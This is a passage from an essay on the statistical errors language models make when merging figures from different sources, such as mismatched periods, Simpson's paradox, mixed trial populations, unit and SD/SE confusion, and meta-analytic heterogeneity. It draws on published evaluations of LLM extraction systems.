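Another code, "evidence fusion failure", is the closest to a synthesis error. It applies when a model fails to combine several pieces of evidence correctly. The paper reports the code's frequency only in a chart and doesn't discuss it among the main findings. A grader who can't see the evidence would also have difficulty recognizing this failure.

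Models did far worse when they depended on a search program to find the passages. On a sample of 500 cross-year questions, GPT-5 got at most 18.8% right with any search method tested. Companies repeat much of their wording from one annual report to the next, so a search can easily return the right paragraph from the wrong year. Keyword search found evidence from the right year 94.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a method that matches passages by meaning, probably because keyword search can match the year exactly. Sorting the passages by company and year before a keyword search raised coverage of the right years from 94.6% to 98.7%.

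### Mixed periods in stock analysis

In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026), Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk of Spain's securities regulator found time errors in a more natural setting. Each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main stock index by how likely each was to beat the market. They used a simple question, a detailed prompt that specified twelve measures and their weights, and a dialogue in which a person corrected the model's mistakes. They identified 22 kinds of failure in the answers and sorted them into four groups: finding data, interpreting financial measures, calculating, and explaining or correcting the work.

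In a synthesis error called "temporal mismatch", a model combines figures from periods that are not comparable. In one example, a model used a company's earnings per share for 2025 with its share price from 2024. Investors divide the price by the earnings per share to judge whether a share is expensive. Suppose that between 2024 and 2025 the price rose from €30 to €45 and earnings per share rose from €2 to €3. The ratio was 15 in both years, but the mixed figures give 30 ÷ 3 = 10, which makes the share look a third cheaper relative to earnings than it was.

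The dates of combined figures don't always have to match. Analysts routinely divide a company's current share price by last year's earnings per share, because those are the latest earnings the company has reported. This works as long as the writer uses the same convention for every company.

In a "carryover error", the model shows new calculations but repeats the final score from an earlier answer in the same conversation, so an old result appears with a new date. Other failures on the list involve the wrong company or mixed currencies. The list shows that such errors occur in ordinary use, but Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk give no error rates because, they say, these depend heavily on the prompt, the model and chance. They report that the models improved considerably over the ten months, but that failures in every group still occurred in January 2026.

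### Signs of a time error

The easiest sign to spot is a jump where two sources meet. If index B in the earlier example stood at 104 in 2021, the unlinked series would run 108, 110, 104, 115 and show prices falling by 5% in 2021, when B shows a rise of 4%. Actual prices and revenues also jump, so a reviewer should check whether the jump falls exactly where the source, the base year or the method changes. Readers can't see the jump if a text gives only the first and last values.

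A growth rate that no source reports is also worth checking, although many correct derived figures don't appear in any source either. The reviewer can often test the rate against its parts. Index B shows a rise of 15% from 2020 to 2023, and index A shows that prices also rose the year before, so a total rise of 6.5% over the whole period is impossible. A mismatch like this reveals an error but not its cause, which may lie within a single document. For example, the IMF's own chapter gives index values of 102.45 for March and 103.42 for April, a rise of 0.95%, but reports a monthly rise of 1.36% because its printed calculation uses 103.84 for April.

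A missing date is the hardest sign to notice, because the sentence reads well without it. "Revenue rose to $90 million" leaves out both the period and the starting point, and "the index stands at 115" means little without a base year. The reviewer should add the missing dates from the source. If the source doesn't give them, the figure may still be worth reporting alone, but the writer should not calculate a change from it.

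## Combining figures from different populations

Two figures can describe the same treatment in the same year and still cover different groups of people. Readers can't interpret a percentage without knowing which group it describes and how large that group is. Suppose one report finds that 9 of 10 patients (90%) recovered on a drug, and another finds that 500 of 1,000 (50%) did. A model that averages the two percentages will write that 70% recovered, but the combined figure is 509 of 1,010 patients, or 50.4%.

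To combine the rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the writer has to weight each one by the size of its group, *n*:

combined rate = (*n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

The simple average gives the same answer only if the groups are equally large or the rates are equal. If the reports leave out the group sizes, the writer can say only that the combined rate is between 50% and 90%. The formula also works only if no patient appears in both reports.

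### Simpson's paradox

Adding up the counts fixes that example, but it can be badly misleading when the figures compare two treatments. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared ways of removing kidney stones. They counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Open surgery (treatment A) succeeded in 78% of 350 patients. Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a form of keyhole surgery (treatment B), succeeded in 83% of another 350.

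*Confounding*, a post on the computer scientist Léon Bottou's website, splits these patients by the size of their stones. Imagine that each size comes from a separate report, and that both reports are correct:

| Report | A: open surgery | B: keyhole surgery | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | +6.4 points |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | +4.3 points |
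| Counts added together | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | −4.6 points |

Treatment A does better than treatment B in each report but worse when the patients from both are combined. A model that read both reports correctly and then combined the patients would recommend B.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) traces it to work by Pearson in 1899 and Yule in 1903. The reversal happened here because doctors tried to avoid open surgery unless the stones were very large. Large stones were harder to treat by either method, and they made up 75% of A's cases but 23% of B's.

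Only some differences between groups can reverse a result. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* measures the associations in these data on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means perfect. The association is 0.06 between treatment and outcome, 0.20 between stone size and outcome, and 0.52 between stone size and treatment. Stone size reverses the result because the product of its two associations, 0.20 × 0.52 = 0.10, is greater than 0.06 and works in B's favour. If doctors had given both treatments to a similar mix of patients, the 0.52 would have been close to zero and the totals would have favoured the better treatment.

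### Comparing first, then weighting

The sound way to merge the two reports is to compare A with B inside each one and then average the differences. One common method is the Mantel-Haenszel risk difference:

RD = Σ *w*ᵢ(*p*ᴬᵢ − *p*ᴮᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = *n*ᴬᵢ*n*ᴮᵢ / (*n*ᴬᵢ + *n*ᴮᵢ)

Here *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of patients for each treatment in report *i*. A report gets a large weight only if it has many patients on both treatments, since a report with 1,000 patients on A and two on B reveals little about the difference. The weight is 87 × 270 / 357 = 65.8 for small stones and 263 × 80 / 343 = 61.3 for large ones, so the combined difference is:

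(65.8 × 6.4 + 61.3 × 4.3) / (65.8 + 61.3) = 5.4 points in favour of A

An average of this kind always lies between the smallest and the largest difference, so if A does better in every report, it also does better in the average. The raw totals can reverse this result because large stones have a weight of 75% in A's rate and 23% in B's. Researchers who pool many studies more often weight each result by its precision, after checking whether the results vary more than they would by chance.

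A writer can also calculate how each treatment would have done with the same mix of patients. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones. With that mix, A would have succeeded in 83.3% of cases and B in 77.9%, again a difference of 5.4 points. *Causal Confirmation Measures* reweights the data in this way and also concludes that A is better.

The simple average of the percentages, which failed in the opening example, ranks the treatments correctly here (83.1% for A and 77.7% for B), while adding up the counts puts them in the wrong order. So the right way for a model to merge figures depends on whether it is estimating a rate for everyone or comparing two treatments.

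The evidence for A is also weaker than usually suggested. The 95% confidence interval for A's 5.4-point advantage runs from about −1 to 12, so chance could explain all of it. The study's third main treatment, which breaks up stones with shock waves from outside the body, succeeded in 92% of 328 patients. *Confounding* accepts that figure as the best result but doesn't break it down by stone size, and it could be inflated for the same reason as B's 83%.

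### When to adjust for the group

Stone size is a confounder because it affected both the doctor's choice of treatment and the chance of success. A writer who wants to know which treatment works better should adjust for it, as above.

Adjusting is wrong if the treatment itself moves people from one group to the other. Suppose the same 700 results came from a trial that randomly assigned patients to two drugs for preventing heart attacks. The rows now show patients whose blood pressure was normal after a month and patients whose blood pressure was still high. Drug B brought 270 of its 350 patients to normal blood pressure, and drug A only 87. Within each row, A looks better, but comparing within rows leaves out B's main benefit of moving far more patients into the healthier row. The right comparison is between the totals, 83% for B and 78% for A.

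Every number in this example is the same as in the kidney-stone table, so no calculation can show which answer is right. The writer needs to know how the groups were formed, in particular whether people belonged to them before treatment began. A model that has only the numbers should report the results for each group and explain why the total differs.

Some questions can be answered with unadjusted figures. If a hospital wants to know how many of its patients still had stones to deal with, the answer is 77 after open surgery and 61 after keyhole surgery, whatever the reasons. Likewise, a town with many old people needs more undertakers, even if its age-adjusted death rate is low.

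Adjusting for one confounder doesn't rule out others. *Confounding* gives the example of experienced surgeons, whose availability could have affected both the choice of treatment and its success. If so, adjusting for that might reverse the result again. Random assignment prevents such confounding, because then only chance can make the groups differ. For studies without random assignment, "A did better among patients with stones of similar size" is a safer claim than "A works better".

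The choice of population can introduce bias before anyone compares the figures. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* discusses a review of whether resting the brain speeds recovery from concussion. The reviewers could include everyone with a concussion, only people with minor ones, only athletes or only children. A model asked only whether rest helps may find one source on each group, and it should determine which group the question is about before comparing recovery times.

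### Intention-to-treat and per-protocol results

A single clinical trial can report two correct percentages for the same drug, because some patients don't take it as planned. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every patient in the group to which the researchers assigned them, even those who stopped or switched. A per-protocol analysis covers patients who kept to the assigned treatment. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026) says the two "answer different questions". Roughly, the first estimates the effect of prescribing the drug, and the second estimates the effect of continuing to take it.

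Suppose researchers assign 100 patients to a drug. Of the 80 who finish the course, 56 recover, and of the 20 who stop early, 4 recover. The intention-to-treat rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%, and the per-protocol rate is 56 out of 80, or 70%. If another trial reports an intention-to-treat rate of 65% for a rival drug, a model that compares 70% with 65% will favour the first drug, even though the rival has the higher intention-to-treat rate, 65% against 60%.

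A model can also divide the 56 recoveries in one table by the 100 patients in another. The result, 56%, is not the recovery rate of either group. Reviewers can catch some of these mistakes by calculating the group size from the reported figures. If a paper reports 56 recoveries and a rate of 70%, the group had 56 / 0.70 = 80 members, so the rate can't cover all 100 patients.

The per-protocol figure can mislead even on its own. Patients who feel worse may be more likely to stop treatment, in which case those who remain were healthier to begin with. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) warns that the common practice of dropping patients who deviated from the protocol, without adjusting for such differences, may bias the results. Researchers can adjust by giving extra weight to patients who stayed but resemble those who left,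 but this works only if they measured the relevant characteristics.

Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, describe a system in which Claude models screen medical studies, extract their results and draft a meta-analysis, which combines the studies statistically. They list "confusing intention-to-treat and per-protocol populations" among the ways extraction fails, along with reading the wrong table and misidentifying a trial's main outcome. They don't report how often these errors occur, because they had not yet tested the system's accuracy. They require a person to review the items that the software flags, but I doubt that range checks would flag many per-protocol figures, because these look normal.

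Checking that a number appears in the source doesn't establish that it describes the right population. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), another automated system, has a model verify each extracted statistic against the paper. Its instructions require digits to match exactly (3.77 and 3.78 "are NOT the same") and exclude numbers that describe other studies. But when a review requires the intention-to-treat result, a per-protocol result reported in the same paper can still satisfy those rules.

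*MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to address this difficulty. Before extraction, the system defines each result it needs by the comparison, population, outcome, time point and conditions of analysis. If it can't identify a single matching result, it leaves the entry incomplete or ambiguous instead of mixing numbers from different populations. In a test on seven reviews, it scored 77.0 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both wrong and missing results, about 10 points more than the best competing system. That score covers errors of every kind, so it doesn't show how many population errors remain. Xie and colleagues also traced saved outputs from three systems and found that some mismatched results changed the numbers used in the statistical analysis and carried through to the final report.

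### How well models connect results to groups

Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested whether models keep the parts of a result together. One expert recorded the correct answers by hand for 52 papers from civil engineering, medicine, agriculture, environmental science and social science. GPT-5.2 and an open model, Qwen3-VL, then extracted facts of increasing complexity from the papers. The simplest tasks required one item, such as the country of the study. Harder tasks required items that belong together, such as a population and its sample size. The hardest required two variables, which one was meant to predict the other, the statistical method, the size of the effect and any conditions that applied.

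The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. A perfect score is 1. The models received either one paper at a time or all the papers from a field at once.

| Task | Qwen3-VL, one paper | GPT-5.2, one paper | Qwen3-VL, all papers | GPT-5.2, all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, sample size or population alone | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
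| Population with its country, sample size or both | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Statistical method or variables alone | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Variables with their units, roles, method or effect | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Counts and averages of sample sizes | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Counts and lists of methods and variables | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| All tasks | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

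Scores fell by half or more when the models had to join items, but much of the drop comes from the difficulty of identifying the population at all. Tan and D'Souza conclude that the models recognize individual facts fairly well but fail to keep them connected, which fits their own figures less well for populations. Averaged over both models and both kinds of input, the models scored 0.72 for countries and 0.70 for sample sizes, but only 0.35 for populations. Every task in the second row of the table includes the population, and the average score there is 0.24. The drop from 0.35 to 0.24 is therefore a better measure of how much joining lowers scores.

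The 0.35 may be too harsh. Writers can describe a group of patients in many more ways than they can name a country, and the scoring depended partly on another model's judgment of whether two descriptions matched. Nobody checked the expert's answers against a second person's.

Tan and D'Souza examined 2,403 wrong answers that models gave in two of the harder tasks when reading one paper at a time. Both tasks asked for pairs of variables with their method, and one also asked for effect sizes and conditions. In 518 of the wrong answers (21.6%), the pair of variables was real but the model had attached it to a method, effect or condition from another analysis. This happened most often in papers that used the same variables in several analyses. A paper that reports one correlation for men and another for women would be likely to cause this error, although Tan and D'Souza don't count errors about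 subgroups separately. In a larger set of 4,430 wrong answers, 15.5% had swapped the predictor and the outcome. Both percentages are shares of the errors, not of all answers.

The result for the hardest task is difficult to interpret. The paper gives an F1 score of 0.00 for both models, but also reports that they found on average 45% of the correct results in papers with one to five results, and 32% in papers with 31 or more. If the models found a third of the results, F1 could round to zero only if they gave hundreds of wrong answers for every right one, and the paper's counts of wrong answers are far too low for that. One of the figures probably comes from a looser way of matching answers. If the researchers used the same method for all papers, the decline from 45% to 32% still suggests that models leave out a larger share of the results when a paper reports many.

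Leaving out one paper can badly distort a combined figure. The nine medical papers cover 1,391,776 people, and one paper accounts for 1,323,052 of them. The average sample size is about 155,000, but a model that missed the largest paper would get about 8,600. That paper would also have 95% of the weight in a rate pooled by adding up the counts from all nine. Tan and D'Souza found that the models got the average sample size wrong in over 60% of cases. The models had to do the arithmetic without running code, though most current agents can run it.

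Reading all the papers together lowered both models' overall scores, though GPT-5.2's fell much less than Qwen3-VL's. In agriculture, GPT-5.2 did better with all the papers at once (0.27 against 0.23). GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how today's best models would do.

A model reviewing the finished table may miss misplaced results. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers swapped rows and columns in a table of correct data from ten sources, so that some results were under the wrong source and others under the wrong heading. The model flagged none of the 40 wrong cells and gave page numbers for them, presumably because the data appeared somewhere in the sources.

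### Groups that change during an analysis

Agents that analyse data can also lose track of populations defined earlier in the same analysis. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 68 long analyses based on public notebooks from Kaggle, a data science website. Each analysis is a series of about 33 requests, many of which depend on earlier ones. For example, a user might define "high-activity users" as people with at least 10 sessions, later raise the cutoff to 20, and then ask for a result under the original definition. The same label then refers to different groups at different points, so the percentages calculated from it change too.

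The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% of the requests correctly, averaged over the 68 analyses. Across all five, accuracy was 44% on requests that set up a new definition or result, 32% on those that changed an existing one and 22% on those that returned to an earlier version. Later requests may also be harder for other reasons, and many of the changes are to formulas rather than groups. Still, the pattern is consistent with models often using the wrong version of a group.

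In their guide to classifying mistakes, Xu and colleagues define two relevant kinds. One is calculating over the wrong population, such as ranking a school among the current candidates when the user wanted its rank among all schools. The other is choosing the wrong unit of analysis, such as counting restaurants instead of orders. Suppose one restaurant delivers 10% of its 900 orders late and another delivers 50% of its 100 orders late. The average of the two restaurants' late rates is 30%, but 14% of all orders are late. Both figures are correct, but a customer who wants to know the chance that a random order is late needs the second.

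The study gives no separate rate for either mistake. Both belong to a broader category of statistical and domain errors. Using an outdated group of candidates usually falls under "state management", which covers using the wrong version of any earlier result. State management errors, forgotten instructions and mistakes carried over from earlier answers together made up 52% to 69% of failures, depending on the model, and carried-over mistakes were the largest part. An agent that selects the wrong customers in its third answer can make no further mistakes and still report the wrong percentage in its thirtieth.

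## Converting and averaging measurements

Two sources may describe similar people over the same period but give figures that a writer can't average directly, because one uses pounds and the other kilograms, or because the researchers used different questionnaires. The most detailed rules for merging them come from medicine, in the handbook of Cochrane, an international network that reviews evidence on treatments. In outline, the writer converts the units, checks that the instruments measure the same thing, chooses a common way to express the results, weights them, tests whether they vary more than chance would explain, and only then decides whether to report an average. A language model can skip any of these steps and still produce a plausible number.

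### Units and currencies

Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, advise reviewers to use a fixed conversion factor when one exists. Suppose one diet study reports an average loss of 5 kilograms and an equally large one reports 11 pounds. Eleven pounds is about 5 kilograms, so the combined average is about 5 kilograms, but a model that averages 5 and 11 without converting the units gets 8.

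Temperatures need more care because the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales have different zero points. Converting a Celsius temperature to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, so 38°C is 100.4°F. For a change in temperature, the 32 is left out. A drug that lowers a fever by 1°C lowers it by 1.8°F, but a model that applies the full formula will report a drop of 33.8°F.

Exchange rates change, so every currency conversion needs a date. Accountants normally convert a year's revenue at the year's average exchange rate, and a debt at the rate on the day of the balance sheet. Even a correct conversion can create a false trend. If a company sells €100 million in each of two years while the average price of a euro rises from $1.00 to $1.10, its sales grow by 10% in dollars but stay flat in euros. To find out whether the business grew, a writer should calculate the growth in euros or convert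 both years at the same rate.

### Checking what the instruments measure

Two depression questionnaires may both report "points", but a high score can mean severe depression on one and good health on the other. If a drug improves patients by 5 points on each, the changes are −5 and +5, and a model that averages them will report no effect. Cochrane requires reviewers to make all scales run in the same direction, for example by multiplying the average scores from one set of studies by −1.

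Scales that run in the same direction may measure different things, such as pain and disability. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, tell reviewers to pool studies only if the participants, treatments, comparisons and outcomes are similar enough to give a clinically meaningful answer. They add that combining apples and oranges is reasonable when the question is about fruit. A reviewer may average trials of several drugs from one class to learn how well the class works, but the average won't show which drug a patient should take.

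Each person should also count only once in the average. If a trial compares two doses of a drug with the same placebo group, including both comparisons counts the placebo patients twice and makes the average look more precise than it is. The same happens when a model treats one trial's results at six months and at one year as two studies.

### Choosing a common effect measure

If all the studies use the same scale, the writer can compare treated and untreated patients by subtracting one average from the other. If the scales differ, reviewers usually divide that difference by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how far individuals typically lie from their group's average. For *n* people with scores *x* and an average of *x̄*:

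SD = √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² / (*n* − 1))

The result is the standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average with treatment − average without) / SD

For example, a drug might lower scores by 4 points on a scale with an SD of 8, and by 2.5 points on another scale with an SD of 5. The SMD is −0.5 in both cases. Cochrane reviews use a version called Hedges' *g*, which pools the SDs of both groups and corrects for small samples.

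Standardized mean differences (SMDs) are comparable across trials only if the trials' standard deviations (SDs) differ solely because their scales do. Suppose two trials use the same questionnaire and find the same 4-point benefit, but one admits only patients with similar symptoms (SD 8) and the other admits almost anyone (SD 16). The SMDs are 0.5 and 0.25, so the drug seems half as effective in the second trial.

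A similar problem arises when some studies report final scores and others report changes from the start. In an example from Higgins and colleagues, the SD is about 7 for final scores and about 4.4 for changes. A 2-point benefit would be an SMD of 0.29 or 0.46, depending on which SD the writer used. Deeks and colleagues advise against mixing the two kinds of SMD, although they cite a study of 21 osteoarthritis meta-analyses in which the choice made no detectable difference. Unstandardised differences from randomised trials don't have this problem.

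Risk ratios and odds ratios are easy to confuse. If 80% of patients recover with a treatment and 60% without it, the risk ratio is 80/60 = 1.33. The odds ratio compares the odds of recovery, 80 to 20 and 60 to 40, and comes to 2.67. If one paper reports 1.33 and another reports 2.67, both may describe the same effect. A model that takes both for risk ratios and averages them will get 2 and write that the treatment doubles the chance of recovery.

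Even ratios of the same kind should not be averaged directly. An odds ratio of 0.5 halves the odds and an odds ratio of 2 doubles them, so their average should be 1, meaning no effect, but their simple average is 1.25. Reviewers therefore average the logarithms and convert the result back, which gives 1.

### Standard deviation and standard error

To weight the studies, the writer needs to know how precise each one is. The standard error (SE) measures how far a study's average is likely to lie from the true average:

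SE = SD / √*n*

With 100 people, the standard error (SE) of a mean is a tenth of the standard deviation (SD). Papers often give either one after a "±" sign and identify it in a footnote or the methods section, or not at all. Higgins and colleagues call mistaking an SE for an SD "a particularly misleading error" and note that the original papers sometimes confuse the two.

If a paper gives neither, the writer can often calculate the SD of a group from what it does report:

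| Reported for one group | How to get the SD |
|---|---|
| Standard error of the average | Multiply by √*n* |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | Divide its width by 3.92, then multiply by √*n* (small groups need a slightly larger divisor) |
| Interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the people | Divide by 1.35, if the group is large and the scores follow a bell curve |
| Lowest and highest value | Higgins and colleagues advise against estimating it |

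These conversions apply to one group. Converting the SE of a difference between two groups to an SD requires a different formula, SD = SE / √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂). In an example from the same chapter, the groups have 25 and 22 people and the SE of the difference is 1.37, which gives an SD of 4.7. A model that multiplied 1.37 by the square root of the total number of people, 47, would get 9.4.

### Weighting and heterogeneity

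The most common way to pool results is inverse-variance weighting, which gives each study a weight of one divided by its squared standard error. If *Yᵢ* is the result of study *i*:

pooled result = Σ *wᵢYᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = 1 / SE*ᵢ*²

Inverse-variance weighting gives a study with half the standard error of another four times the weight. It works badly for rare events, where the standard errors are unreliable.

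The next step is to check for heterogeneity, meaning variation between the results beyond what chance would produce. The usual statistic is Cochran's *Q*, given here as in *From review to synthesis*:

*Q* = Σ *wᵢ*(*Yᵢ* − pooled result)²

If only chance separates the studies, *Q* should be close to its degrees of freedom (df), which is the number of studies minus one. I-squared (*I*²) turns the excess into a percentage:

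*I*² = 100% × (*Q* − df) / *Q*

*A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* explains that reviewers set negative values of I², a measure of heterogeneity between studies, to zero. Deeks and colleagues offer a rough guide in which an I² of up to 40% might not matter and 75% or more is considerable heterogeneity, though they warn against treating these as strict thresholds.

### One pair of studies, read three ways

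Suppose two studies of 100 people each measure how a treatment changes a symptom score. Study A reports a mean change of −6 ± 1, where 1 is the standard error, and study B reports −2 ± 10, where 10 is the standard deviation. B's standard error is then 10/√100 = 1, the same as A's, so the studies get equal weight and the pooled mean change is −4. *Q* is (−6 + 4)² + (−2 + 4)² = 8, and *I*² is (8 − 1)/8 = 87.5%.

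The table also shows what happens if a model gives both numbers the same label:

| How the model reads the "±" | SE of A | SE of B | Weight of A | Pooled result (95% interval) | *Q* | *I*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is an SE, B is an SD (correct) | 1 | 1 | 50% | −4.00 (−5.4 to −2.6) | 8.0 | 87.5% |
| Both are SEs | 1 | 10 | 99% | −5.96 (−7.9 to −4.0) | 0.2 | 0% |
| Both are SDs | 0.1 | 1 | 99% | −5.96 (−6.2 to −5.8) | 15.8 | 93.7% |

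Both misreadings give study B almost no weight and overstate the benefit by half. Reading both numbers as standard errors also removes the warning, because *I*² falls to zero. With an SE of 10, study B is so imprecise that it is compatible with almost any result, including A's. A reader would see two studies that appear to agree, and every number in the calculation would match its source.

Reading both as standard deviations makes the studies look too precise, which can make consistent results look heterogeneous. Suppose two other studies of 100 people each find changes of −4.5 and −3.5, each with a true SE of 1. Their *I*² is 0%, but if a model mistakes the SEs for SDs, *I*² rises to 98%. This is why Deeks and colleagues list checking the data as the first response to a high *I*².

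A careful reviewer could catch either mistake. If "± 10" were a standard error, individual changes in study B would have an SD of 100, which is impossible on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 60. If "± 1" were an SD, nearly everyone in study A would have improved by between 4 and 8 points, and few treatments work so evenly. Significance tests also help, because a fall of 2 points can't be statistically significant if its standard error is 10.

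### Deciding whether to pool

Even the correct average of −4 may not describe any patient. The treatment may lower scores by about 6 points in one kind of patient and 2 in another. Comparing treatments within each study before averaging prevents the reversal seen in the kidney-stone data, but not this problem.

Deeks and colleagues list "Do not do a meta-analysis" among the options when results vary a lot, particularly if some studies find benefit and others harm. The writer can instead report both results and say that the sources don't explain the difference. If there are many studies, the reviewer can look for a cause, such as dose or age, but an explanation found after seeing the results is only a hypothesis.

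Another option is a random-effects analysis, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. It estimates the variance of the true effects, *τ*², and adds it to each study's squared standard error. In the example, a standard method gives a *τ*² of 7. The average stays at −4, but its 95% interval widens to between −7.9 and −0.1. With only two studies, that interval is a rough estimate. It also describes uncertainty about the average effect, so it doesn't show how much the effect varies between groups.

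*I*² can't settle the decision alone. It compares the variation between studies with their imprecision, so it rises as studies get larger. Many researchers misread it as the amount of heterogeneity, as Higgins and López-López explain in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* (2025). If the results stay at −6 and −2 and the SD at 10, *I*² is 50% with 25 people per study and 97% with 400, although the gap is 4 points each time.

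The value of *I*² also depends on how the reviewer calculates it. For 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine, Higgins and López-López got values from 47% to 94% with different published methods, and 92% with the usual one. *I*² is especially unstable with few studies, and they cite a median of three studies per meta-analysis in health research. If a model writes "heterogeneity was low (*I*² = 0%)" about three small trials, the statement is stronger than the statistic can support.

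### Missing units and abbreviations

Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, tested 17 models on hospital records of vital signs such as temperature, heart rate and blood pressure. Some questions asked for a single value. Others, which the paper calls aggregation questions, asked how many of a patient's records met a condition, such as a fast heartbeat. For 14 of the models, the researchers also changed how the records were written without changing any measurement. The table shows the percentage of 201 counting questions that models answered correctly.

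| Format of the records | Average of 14 models | GPT-4.1-mini | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full names and units | 46.4 | 82.1 | 59.7 |
| Units removed | 45.1 | 81.8 | 57.7 |
| Names abbreviated ("hr" for heart rate) | 43.0 | 80.8 | 53.5 |
| Units removed and names abbreviated | 41.6 | 79.2 | 44.8 |
| Different punctuation between name and value | 44.6 | 81.1 | 53.7 |

Nguyen and colleagues name abbreviations and missing units as the main causes of error, and call the effect of punctuation negligible. The averages support the claim about abbreviations but not the one about units, since changing the punctuation lowered scores slightly more than removing the units did. The combined change lowered Phi-3.5-mini's score sharply, while GPT-4.1-mini answered only about six fewer of the 201 questions correctly, which could be chance.

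All the records in this test used the same units, so removing the units took away a clue but never hid a mismatch. When one study reports pounds and another kilograms, the unit may be the only sign that the figures need converting. The test therefore doesn't show that models can do without units when they merge sources.

The study gives clearer evidence that reading numbers is easier than combining them. When records were written in the style of real clinical notes, GPT-5 found 99% of single values but got only 62% of the counts right. Flaws in the test may explain some of the wrong counts. A manual check of 100 rewritten records found mistakes in 4% of them, and a patient can have up to 50 records. GPT-5 also counted slightly less accurately than the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini in every format, which may mean some questions were unclear.

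### An automated meta-analysis beside a published one

The *AutoSynthesis* system uses a language model to find studies and extract their results, and ordinary code to calculate the effects and pool them. Its developers asked it whether messages written by language models persuade people better than other messages, mostly written by humans. They compared its answer with a 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel.

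| | Published meta-analysis | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 7 | 8 |
| Effects pooled | 12 | 20 |
| Pooled effect (Hedges' *g*) | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |
| *I*² | 76% | 88% |

The paper presents this as close agreement because the two estimates differ by 0.12, within a tolerance of 0.20 taken from earlier research. That tolerance is larger than either estimate. A result of −0.15, meaning that language models persuade less well than humans, would also have counted as agreement. The intervals overlap only between 0.059 and 0.093. A reader would also draw different conclusions from the two reviews, since the published one found no clear difference and the automated one found a small advantage for language models.

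The developers trace the gap mainly to which studies the system found and accepted. It missed two of the seven studies in the published review and added three others. One of the three measured which messages people preferred, not which persuaded them, so the system failed to check that the studies measured the same thing. That mistake alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the estimate stayed between about 0.13 and 0.16 when any one result was left out. Another added study came out after the published review's search ended, so part of the difference may reflect newer evidence.

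Extraction may have contributed more than the developers suggest. They could match seven effects across the two analyses, with a correlation of 0.69. The correlation should have been close to 1 if both teams had taken the same results from the same papers, though an estimate from seven pairs is very uncertain.

The pooled effect of 0.14 also averages over large differences between topics. The effect was 0.33 for general persuasion, 0.18 for politics and −0.02 for health, so someone planning a health campaign would learn little from the pooled figure. The system did calculate and report these differences. The paper claims similar agreement in other fields, but gives detailed results only for this comparison.

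### Right direction, wrong size

Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, separated extraction from analysis more cleanly. They studied research on intercropping, the practice of growing two crops together. A 2015 meta-analysis had tested whether pairs of crops use land better when their growing seasons overlap less. It measured land use with the land-equivalent ratio, which divides each crop's yield in the mixture by its yield when grown alone and adds the two results. If the mixture gives 60% of a normal pea harvest and 70% of a normal barley harvest, the ratio is 1.3, so it would take 1.3 hectares of separate crops to match one hectare of the mixture.

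The units cancel only if both yields of a crop are in the same unit. One tonne per hectare is 100 grams per square metre, so a model that takes one yield from a table in grams and the other from a table in tonnes, without converting them, will be wrong by a factor of 100.

Six open models extracted 42 kinds of information from 90 papers. Each was tested with a single prompt, a two-step workflow and a team of agents. The best average score, 0.577 out of 1, came from a single prompt. The score penalises wrong, unsupported and missing values, but it is lenient on some serious mistakes. For example, a number whose only fault is a misplaced decimal point gets half credit, although a yield ten times too high could badly distort an average.

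The more elaborate methods generally did no better. The workflow sometimes lost context when it cut a paper down to labelled passages, and the agents carried early mistakes into later steps. In one case, they produced eight records from a paper that contained three.

The researchers then ran the original statistical analysis on each set of extracted data. In the data that humans extracted from the same 90 papers, the land-equivalent ratio rose by 0.290 as the overlap between seasons went from complete to none (95% interval 0.166 to 0.413). With the single prompt, the effect was positive in all six models' data and statistically significant in five, but it was generally larger than 0.290. Because the statistical model stayed the same, the differences must come from the data that the language models supplied.

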